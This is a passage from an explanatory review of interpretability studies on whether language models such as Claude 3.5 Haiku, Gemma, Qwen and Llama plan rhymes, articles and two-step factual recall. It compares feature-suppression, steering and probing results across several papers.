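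2. The rhyme features excite features on the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The candidate features excite "say rabbit" features at "starving", the last word before the ending, and these raise the logit of "rabbit".

The researchers call the newline the *planning site*. If each word is one token, "rabbit" comes seven tokens after the newline. In Hanna and Ameisen's prompt about financial records, "accountant" comes only two tokens after "is".

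This three-step path greatly simplifies the full graph, which also has features that promote earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One feature in a late layer lowers the logit of "rabbit" while raising those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features of this kind adjust the model's confidence, but they are not sure. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why Haiku attends to the newline when it reaches the end of the line.

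The candidate features seem to be ordinary features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", not features specific to planning. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that Haiku represents a word it plans to write much as it represents a word it reads. But using ordinary word features also makes the labels ambiguous, because a "rabbit" feature on the newline could stand for the end of the next line or just for the poem's topic.

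### Changing the last word

In the first set of tests, the researchers kept the second line as far as "starving", changed features on the newline, and recorded how Haiku finished the line. They used constrained patching and suppressed features by setting them to −10 or −15 times their normal activity. These were the likeliest endings:

| Change on the newline | Endings after "His hunger was like a starving" |
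|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6%; bandit 3%; savage 3% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

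All six rows are evidence about forward planning, the requirement that an early representation causes the later word. They can't be evidence about backward planning, because the researchers kept the words in between fixed.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features is the most direct test. The "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal activity, so Haiku switched to "habit", which was already active. Suppressing both left no clearly preferred candidate.

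The rhyme tests are harder to interpret. The researchers injected only a sound, and Haiku ended the line with "chimpanzee", which matches the sound and fits a line about hunger. Information about the rhyme on the newline therefore clearly affects a word that comes much later. But Haiku could do this without planning the word, by keeping the sound on the newline and choosing the animal only at the end of the line, which would still be improvisation. The case for a planned word rests on the tests that changed the "rabbit" and "habit" features directly and left the rhyme features alone.

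### Steering at other positions

The researchers then repeated one intervention at each position in the text. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected "green", and measured the probability that Haiku would write "green" as the last word. The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it had played the same role, and it also fires on the word "green" in many other texts, even when the word is misspelled.

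Steering worked only on the newline. Injecting "green" near the end of the line, several words later, had no effect. If the injection simply pushed that word into the output, it should have worked at least as well there. This is further evidence of forward planning, and it shows that Haiku reads the coming word from the newline on this prompt. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features adds little to the comparison because they are active only on the newline.

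Models often seem to store information on line breaks and punctuation. Lindsey and colleagues found features for harmful requests on the newlines after a user's message, and they cite earlier work by others that found sentiment information stored on commas. A newline may be a convenient place to store information because it has little meaning of its own and the whole first line is available by the time the model reaches it.

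### Writing towards the planned word

To look for backward planning, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features on the newline appear in it and excite features for comparisons ending in a noun, which usually fire just before phrases such as "like a". So the planned word seems to help Haiku choose "like", three words before "rabbit".

To test this, researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let Haiku continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The change begins with the next word, and the new words fit the new ending.

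In the broadest test on this couplet, Haiku wrote the whole second line afresh, 500 times for each intervention. These were the commonest last words:

| Change on the newline | Last word of the new line |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%; gift, bit, hit and lift 1% each |
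| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3%, lab 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | glee 14%; see 5%; be, happy and free 3% each |

Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated it as an ending, but the share of samples ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it" rose. With 500 samples, the fall in "habit" is unlikely to be chance. The most likely continuation switched from "rabbit" to "habit", as if Haiku had dropped one plan and taken up the other, but the samples as a whole did not show this switch. "Habit" may have fallen because some of the lines that normally end in it are also about rabbits, such as "A rabbit's most desired habit", and the intervention made those less likely too.

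With the "it" rhyme suppressed, no ending was much more likely than the others, but several of the endings Haiku produced match the "ab" sound in "grab". The features for that sound, which the researchers had not altered, are probably responsible.

The "green" result is the best evidence of backward planning. When the line already began "His hunger was like a starving", Haiku completed it with just "green" 17% of the time, and it often added a noun first, as in "gremlin green". When Haiku could write the whole line, it ended with "green" 73% of the time, even though the researchers injected the "green" feature only a third as strongly. The new lines lead up to the word, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". If the plan affected only the last word, letting Haiku write the earlier words should not have helped this much.

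Lindsey and colleagues judged how well the early words fit the ending by reading example lines, without measuring it. Maar and colleagues measure this fit in other models.

### Other poems

All these results come from one couplet. To see whether the effect held in other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, presumably 35 out of 50, with each word tried once per poem.

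This count bears on forward planning. The only evidence for backward planning is the published examples, which vary in quality. After a first line about boxes of books, the "rabbit" injection produced "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where "hop and bounce" prepares well for the ending. After the first line "There once was a bot named Claude", the "green" injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where any adjective would have fit. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". Either the researchers counted near misses or they misplaced the example, but it suggests that the feature pushes Haiku towards the idea of a rabbit and not only the word.

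### Weighing the experiment

The "green" lines and the 25 poems show that Haiku can build a line around a word feature injected on the newline. They don't show that it does so without intervention, particularly since the researchers set the injected feature in the carrot couplet well above its normal activity. To show that Haiku used its own "rabbit" features, they had to suppress them, and the published suppression results all come from this couplet.

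Suppression also does more than remove a feature's influence. Setting the feature to −10 times its normal activity pushes the model away from "rabbit", which might change the ending even if Haiku had barely used the feature. Setting it to zero would be a cleaner test, but as the acronym example showed, mild changes often have little visible effect. The results are more convincing because they were precise. A crude disturbance would probably have damaged the line, but Haiku switched to the other candidate and wrote a sensible phrase to go with it.

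Another objection is that two active candidates look more like a list of options than a decision. The resampling results support this. All 500 normal samples started from the same prompt, so the activations on the newline were identical, yet Haiku ended its lines in different ways. The newline activations therefore can't have fixed the ending. The words that followed narrowed it down, since "rabbit" ended 22% of the lines that Haiku wrote from scratch but had a probability of 81% once the line had reached "starving".

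Lindsey and colleagues treat the two candidate rhymes as a sign of planning. They argue that Haiku does more than predict its own future output, because it considers several endings and changes its line when an intervention favours one of them. This is good evidence against the view that the features are only forecasts, since removing a forecast should not alter what happens. The plan is still looser than the word usually suggests, closer to that of a person who starts writing with a couple of rhymes in mind. The researchers also wonder how a model would represent a more complex plan, which is unlikely to have a ready-made feature of its own.

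The "rabbit" features might be active because the poem mentions a carrot, and not because of how the line will end, since rabbits and carrots often appear together in text. Some of the sampled lines fit this explanation. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku still wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it". With "green" injected, it sometimes used the word in the middle of a line, as in "delighted with the green leafy sheen". These features seem to influence what a line is about as well as its last word.

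The poem's subject can't be the whole explanation, though, because "habit" was also a candidate and has nothing to do with carrots. In the graph, the rhyme features feed into both words. Lindsey and colleagues don't address the carrot as an objection, but their account allows for it, because they think Haiku uses both the poem's meaning and its rhyme to find candidates. A sensible plan for a poem about a carrot would include a rabbit. A useful test would be to replace "carrot" with something unrelated to rabbits, keep "grab it", and check whether the "rabbit" features still appear on the newline and still shape the line.

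How often Haiku plans is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that their CLT may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. These explanations are hard to tell apart using the same CLT, because any plan it misses would be hidden in the error nodes.

Without intervention, Haiku ended about a third of its completions of the carrot couplet in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features together barely changed that share. Haiku may have improvised those endings or prepared them using features that the researchers did not identify.

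Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them. Lindsey and colleagues concede that they chose their few cases because the method had worked on them. They claim only that planning appears to occur in those examples, though they think it is probably more widespread. Anthropic was less cautious in its summary, stating that Claude will plan "many words ahead". Later work on the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 does little to help outsiders, since that model is also closed.

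Hanna and Ameisen view the couplet experiment more favourably. Of the earlier studies of latent planning they discuss, they consider it the only one with causal evidence. But Ameisen worked on both papers, and the experiment partly inspired their two-part definition of planning, so one would expect the experiment to meet that definition.

Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?* that a newline could contain information about the rhyme just because attention copied it from the end of the first line, even if nothing later uses it. The interventions rule this out for Haiku on the carrot couplet, because changing the activations at the newline changed the line that followed. A similar change had almost no effect in most of the open models that Ma and Rui tested.

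## Rhyming couplets in open-weight models

Only Anthropic can rerun the carrot experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but anyone can give the same prompt to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line makes sense and rhymes with "grab it", but the researchers found no sign that the model had planned "habit" before it reached the last word.

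Four later studies covered more couplets or more models. Hanna and Ameisen traced rhymes through transcoder features. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the Haiku interventions with open cross-layer transcoders. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui worked directly on the residual stream, without feature dictionaries. The researchers also differed in what they required as proof:

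| Study | Models | Rhyme material | Method | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | the carrot couplet | SAE features | pushing against a feature for a later word changes the words before it and removes that word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 985 first lines; graphs for up to 100 couplets per model | per-layer transcoders | swapping rhyme features changes the rhyme, and the new line suits it |
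| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 1B to 32B | 1,050 first lines in 10 rhyme families | steering at one token | the rhyme changes, and the new line leads up to it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models from the same families, 0.6B to 70B | 1,200 couplets for probes, 5 pairs of prompts for interventions | probes and swapped activations | the swap changes the rhyme |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | four prompts per model | cross-layer transcoders | an injected word becomes likeliest when injected at one particular position |

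### One couplet in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues use two tests to decide whether a feature plans a later word. First, the word must be among those whose logits the feature raises most. Second, when the researchers steer against the feature at an earlier position and let the model continue writing, the next word and at least one word in between must change, and the later word must disappear. They exclude cases where the text becomes nonsense. The tests require the words in between to change, but don't require the original ones to have suited the later word, so they are easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning.

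In the carrot couplet, no group of features passed both tests at any point before "habit". The researchers then inspected the roughly 26,000 feature activations behind "habit" by hand. Some features responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. This is close to what Anthropic's team had expected to find in Haiku, with one path for the word's sound and another for its meaning.

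This is only one poem, and the tests check for a feature that promotes the later word itself. They would probably miss a case where Gemma 2 2B represented only the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and used that sound throughout the second.

The same tests did find planning in code. The researchers took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solves, and classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fitted neither label clearly. In one task, the model has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and its solution starts by sorting them with "digits.sort()". Features in layer 17 promote "sort" before the model has written "digits". When the researchers steered the model against these features, it started with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits and failed the task.

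Another example is less convincing. The model computes tetrahedral numbers with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the supposed planning feature for the "2" is in the first layer, on the word "find" near the start of the task description. The model has had only one round of attention by then, which is hardly enough to work out a formula. Steering against the feature may just have disrupted how the model processed the task description. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features pass both tests even though only one of the ten words each feature promotes most is related to the task.

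The base version of the model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans it can already form, though the planning tasks may also be harder.

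### Rhyme information that models hold and don't use

Ma and Rui tried to separate the rhyme information that a probe can decode from what a model uses. They had each model write second lines for 1,200 couplets, then trained linear probes to predict the last word from the activations at a single position. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the last word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and a probe on the newline did far better than the one on ordinary text. In the largest models, the newline probe also clearly beat probes on the first tokens of the second line, so the information is concentrated at the line break.

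This advantage grew with model size. The gap in probe accuracy between the newline and the next token rose from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

To see whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the "fright" prompt with the activations at one position replaced by those from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the couplet then rhymed with "fear". One that did ended "and hoped that someone would appear". These are the percentages when they replaced every layer at the position:

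| Family | Sizes | Last word of first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline to choose its rhyme. Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also have decodable rhyme information there, but changing it barely affects the rhyme. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the newline is much too large to be chance.

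In Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations of a single early layer at the last word of the first line can make the model switch rhyme. This stops working around layer 30, just as changes at the newline start to work. The newline effect peaks at 63% in layer 33. Most of it comes from five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads had copied, the model switched rhyme 57% of the time. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

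Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different intervention. They averaged the activations over 85 first lines from rhyme family *A* and 85 from family *B*, then added the difference at one token in one layer:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_A)$$

Steering toward a new rhyme on the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, and most of them produced that rhyme about as often as they rhyme correctly without steering. Steering on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found an SAE feature for words ending in "-ight" that fires on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when nothing is left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the newline.

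Steering on the first line's last word is weak evidence of forward planning, although Maar and colleagues count it as evidence. Replacing the activations of "fright" with those of "fear" is close to changing the word in the prompt, and a model that looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way. A newline has no sound, so an effect from steering there shows that the model has moved the rhyme to the newline and reads it from that position. As in the rhyme tests on Haiku, though, the model may have stored only the sound.

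To test whether the models plan a specific word, Maar and colleagues steered them towards either "night" or "light" at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so information about the sound alone can't favour one of them. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the stronger results for Haiku.

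### An injection just before the rhyme

Jacopin repeated the Haiku position test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The test requires features for rhyming words, which nobody had catalogued in the open dictionaries. To find them, Jacopin compared each feature's decoder direction with every word in the model's vocabulary and grouped the matches by pronunciation. This gave 35 rhyme groups for Gemma, including one with "found", "round", "around" and "ground", and 12 for Llama.

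A search of 2.5 million Gemma features matched 1,883 to programming terms and 628 to cooking terms, but Jacopin judged all of them false positives. For example, features matched to data types and cooking terms represented everyday words, such as "short" meaning brief, or "ground" as in "ground floor". Jacopin concludes that these dictionaries can't be used to test for planning in those domains in the same way, which leaves open whether the models plan there. Features specific to code may not be necessary, though. Nainani and colleagues found their "sort" plan with features that only had to promote the word "sort", and the planned-word features in Haiku were also ordinary word features.

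Jacopin's test used four-line poems with the last word missing. One ends "And found a hidden passage", and the missing word would naturally rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme, injected the "around" feature at each position in turn, and measured the probability of "around" as the next word. The probability stayed near 5 in 100 million for injections at every position but the last, where it rose to 46%. Most injections had much weaker effects. Of 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme in Gemma, 95 had their largest effect at the last position, but the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only nine, and in 98 it stayed below one in a million.

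The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku. Jacopin corrected the claim in a July 2026 revision, because in these models the intervention works on the last token of the prompt and has no effect on the newline. The correction removes most of the similarity to Haiku, where injecting a word worked on the newline and failed near the end of the line. Also, a word injected at the last token of the prompt is simply the next token, which Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning excludes.

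### How Qwen-3 finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs to see how a model gets from the first line to the rhyme. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the smaller models complete the couplets. Qwen-3 14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

In the larger models, the graphs show little sign of preparation for the rhyme until near the end of the second line. There, "near end of line" features activate and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the position. The heads copy the rhyme sound forward, which Qwen-3 represents in pieces, for example with one feature for the vowel in "stayed" and another for the final "d". These features then raise the logits of words like "laid".

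Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can't show that a feature causes a head to look somewhere. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the features on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly:

| Features | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of line | raised fivefold early in the second line | the line stops early |
| End of line | set to −5 times normal after the second line's rhyme | the line runs on |
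| End of line | set to −5 times normal at the end of the first line | the models rhyme less than 20% of the time |
| Near end of line | raised fivefold early in the second line | the rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
| Near end of line | set to −5 times normal in the second line | the models rhyme less than 20% of the time |
| Rhyme sound | old sound set to −3 times normal and another raised sevenfold at the end of the first line | 8B and 14B switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time |

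The figures below 20% are for models larger than 0.6B parameters. A model sometimes kept rhyming when the "near end of line" features were raised, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Redirecting five attention heads away from the end of the first line also made rhymes much rarer, though suppressing the features reduced them more. This supports the idea that the model looks the rhyme up.

The 40% in the last row is lower than the models' usual rhyming rate, but the rule the researchers used to identify rhyme features missed many of them, so part of the old rhyme probably survived. They treat the switch as forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line determines a sound many tokens later. This is the same weak kind of forward planning as in steering on the last word, and the graphs suggest that the model usually retrieves the sound only when it is about to use it.

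### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

The two groups disagree more clearly about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that swapping the rhyme features changed the second line well before its last word. In Qwen-3 8B and 14B, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and steered lines and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often with either line. Without steering, it completed the steered line with a word that fitted the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They conclude that the models do little backward planning, although the larger ones did slightly better with the steered line.

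Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model they tested. In their gap-filling test, which hides the first line, the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They did so almost as often for lines that had been steered towards a new rhyme as for ordinary lines. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards "-ain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead, and "sun and" makes "rain" much easier to guess.

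The two tests measure different things. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line is still present and steering continues to supply the new rhyme, so the model can look it up at the last moment whatever the second line says. A second line that helped only a little would make no visible difference. Maar and colleagues remove that source of information, so their test detects even a slight lean towards the rhyme. Both results could be true of the same model if its lines tend to prepare for the rhyme but it doesn't depend on that preparation. This explanation is untested, because neither group ran the other's test on its own lines.

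Guessing the missing word more often than chance doesn't by itself prove a plan, because both lines of a couplet share a subject, which may favour some words over others. Steering largely avoids this problem, since it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues also blocked the second line's attention to the first line's last word and newline. The model could still plan well with either one blocked, but not with both.

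Their test also can't show how early the preparation begins, since changing only the last few words would be enough to pass it. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B account for much of the effect of steering. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues copied only what these heads compute under steering into the unsteered version, at the point where the two versions diverge. This recovered between 59% and 93% of the shift in the model's preferences. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect word choice at only a few points, usually towards the end of the second line.

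Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in a minority of their graphs, where a feature for a particular word, such as "night", is active shortly before the model writes it. This often happens when a few words must come before the rhyme, as in "in the night". They increased the activation of such features while the models continued unrelated children's stories, then checked whether the word appeared, whether the text was coherent, and whether the model had prepared for the word with a phrase such as "had a recurring dream". Even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of outputs passed all three checks. When Qwen-3 does plan in verse, it seems to plan only the last phrase of a line.

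### Choosing "a" or "an"

The evidence for backward planning is stronger at a distance of one word. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose "a" or "an" correctly on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Every model did well when "a" was correct. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, the two smallest models never did, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

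The 4B and 8B models have the same kind of noun features as the 14B model, but far fewer of these features are active when the models fail to write "an" where it is needed than when they write it correctly. When the researchers multiplied these features by five in the failed cases, the models became much more likely to write "an". Multiplying random features didn't help. So these models have the beginnings of a planning mechanism but often don't activate it strongly enough.

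An "accountant" feature might raise the logit of "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and raised the noun features again. The effect was much weaker, and the change hurt as often as it helped. The noun features therefore work partly through later features that promote "an". In another test, raising the noun features in the middle of a story often produced the noun but seldom an article before it, which also suggests that they don't promote articles on their own.

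A model could write "an accountant" without planning if it treated the phrase as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for Hanna and Ameisen's second test, which used 360 subtraction problems with answers such as "Now there is 1 dog". The verb there depends on a number the model has not yet written. Models from 8B up always chose "is" correctly, while the smallest wrote things like "there are 1 dog" even though they had worked out the number, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle.

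The ability to plan varies by task. Choosing between Spanish "el" and "la" is a similar problem, but no Qwen-3 model got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right, and few noun features were active. Chinese has measure words, which go between a number and a noun and depend on the noun. In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the noun features produced the expected measure word in about half the cases at best. Hanna and Ameisen think models have no general planning mechanism and learn to plan case by case, starting where it most improves their predictions.

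To test the choice between "a" and "an", Maar and colleagues used questions whose answers are nouns such as "eye" or "heart". They steered at the end of the question, before the model had written any of the answer. Steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common in all 23 models, including the smallest. They then gave Gemma 3 27B subtraction problems like Hanna and Ameisen's. On "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost", steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they just added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so steering had changed the answer as well as the verb. This was one of the best cases. Across all test questions, steering from 3 towards 1 produced "is" and "1" each only about 9% of the time. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb 53% of the time but never changed the number.

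Maar and colleagues find planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find reliable planning only at 14 billion. Much of this difference comes from what they measure. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a model picks the right article unaided. Maar and colleagues test whether steering changes how often the model uses each article, and they count even small changes. Their prompts also start with one example of each article, and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. A weak mechanism like the one in Qwen-3 4B could therefore pass their test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

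### Where the studies still disagree

The table combines the couplet results. "Decodable" means a probe on the newline did better than one on the next token. The last column mostly shows results from Maar and colleagues' test with the first line removed, for the model sizes they covered.

| Model | Decodable at the newline | Causes the rhyme | Shapes earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | last word and newline | yes |
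| Gemma 3 1B to 12B | yes, less clearly | last word only | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | not probed, but an "-ight" feature fires there | last word and newline | yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | not probed | not the newline | no, on one couplet |
| Qwen-3 32B | yes | last word only | yes |
| Qwen-3 0.6B to 14B | not clearly, up to 8B | last word only, clearly from 4B | disputed |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | last word only | not tested |
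| Llama 3 1B to 8B | not clearly | last word only | yes |

Jacopin tried six ways of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B before turning to suppression and injection with transcoder features, and all six failed. Several were close to methods that worked for Maar and colleagues and for Ma and Rui. Where the researchers intervened probably explains most of the difference in results. Jacopin intervened at the end of the prompt and counted a success only if one particular word became the model's first choice. The other researchers intervened at the end of the first line, let the model continue writing, and accepted any word with the right rhyme. In the revised paper, Jacopin no longer claims that transcoders are necessary in general.

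Jacopin also suggests that Llama 3.2 1B can find candidate rhymes but, with only 16 layers, is too shallow to retain one. Ma and Rui's results make this doubtful, since their 1B Llama model switched to the new rhyme in 59% of completions.

The contrast between Haiku and Gemma 2 2B on the carrot prompt is harder to explain because the models differ in size and training, and the researchers used different dictionaries and tests. Gemma 2 9B would be a better comparison because it belongs to the same family as the 2B model and uses the newline. If it represented "habit" or "rabbit" there, that would suggest the contrast comes from the models rather than the methods.

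No one knows why so few models use the newline, either. Size alone can't be the reason, because Gemma 2 9B uses it and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Tokenization may be a factor, since Gemma splits the comma and the line break into two tokens while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. But Gemma 3 12B also splits them, and changing its newline had no effect in any of Ma and Rui's 100 completions.

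## Two-step recall: the capital of the state containing Dallas

A model can also reason through an intermediate step that it doesn't write down, without planning a later word. To complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", most people would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a 98% probability as the next word, without writing "Texas" first. Lindsey and colleagues introduced their study of Haiku with this example.

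Haiku might have no "Texas" step and could instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues summarise earlier tests of two-step recall in models as evidence that it happens, to varying degrees in different contexts.

The prompt is easier to test than the carrot couplet because the hidden step and the output each have only one correct value. If Haiku uses "Texas" to find the answer, replacing "Texas" with "California" should produce "Sacramento".

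### The graph for "Austin"

The simplified graph has six supernodes. "Dallas", "state" and "capital" represent words in the prompt, "Texas" represents the unstated intermediate step, and "say a capital" and "say Austin" promote the output "Austin".

Some features were easy to assign, such as the four in the "capital" supernode that fire most strongly on the word itself and another that fires on phrases for "capital" in several languages, including Turkish and Hindi. Others took more judgement. One feature fires on texts about landmarks in central Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues put it in the "say Austin" group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most. The features in the "Texas" supernode each cover a particular Texas-related context, and the researchers treat them together as a representation of the state. None of them is specific to Dallas or Austin, and including Austin features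 would have made the second step trivial.

The graph has four main paths:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", excites "Texas".
- "Capital" excites "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also excites "say Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The last path is a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step path. Training rewards only the final prediction, so it doesn't push the model towards a single route, and the contributions of both paths add up in the residual stream. The shortcut may only reflect how often "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together. It may also be partly an artefact, since a CLT can merge several of the model's steps into one edge.

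### Suppressing each group

To check the graph against Haiku itself, the researchers set each group of features in turn to −2 times its normal activity, a much milder change than the −10 or −15 they used on the couplet. These were the likeliest completions:

| Suppressed features | Completions |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| "Dallas" | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
| "Capital" | Texas 66%, the 6%, larger 3% |
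| "Say a capital" | Texas 76%, located 4%, Houston 3% |
| "Texas" | located 8%, not 7%, Austin 6% |
| "State" | Austin 91% |

Haiku still named a state capital when the "Dallas" features were suppressed, but for the wrong state, and when the "capital" features were suppressed it named the correct state instead of its capital. These are the mistakes one would expect from a model that had lost one of two separate steps. The model's internal features followed the same pattern. Suppressing "Dallas" switched off "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and suppressing "capital" did the reverse. As with all constrained patching, some of these internal changes could be automatic, but the changes in the completions are not.

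Suppressing "Texas" left the "Dallas" features active, so the shortcut was still available, yet the probability of "Austin" fell to 6%. The shortcut evidently could not produce the answer alone under these conditions. How much it normally contributes is unclear, because the negative setting also pushes the model away from "Austin" itself. It is also unclear why suppressing "Texas" didn't make Haiku name another state's capital, as suppressing "Dallas" did. Perhaps the still-active "Dallas" features counted against the other states.

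### Swapping Texas for other places

Suppressing the "Texas" features shows that Haiku relies on them, but not that they determine which state's capital it recalls. To test that, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with "California" features leading to "Sacramento". They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, and Haiku completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

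They repeated the swap with features from four more prompts, always with "Texas" at −2 times its normal activity:

| Source of the features | Injected features | Strength | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| the state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| the province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
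| the country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| the empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

Haiku can't have memorised these answers, since hardly any text would give Victoria as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The later steps seem to find the capital of whatever place the features represent. Haiku must still have been using the request for a capital, since it answered "Sacramento" and "Victoria" rather than the much larger Los Angeles and Vancouver. "Atlanta" is weaker evidence because it is also Georgia's largest city, so the injected features might simply have pushed Haiku towards a famous city in the new place.

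Swaps to places that aren't US states needed an injection four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt activates. The prompt still contains the word "state", and one of the "say a capital" features promotes US state capitals, so it would help "Sacramento" but not "Beijing". The China features would then have to contribute more to the answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation. One test would be to inject the same China features into a question about the capital of a country and see whether a weaker injection is enough.

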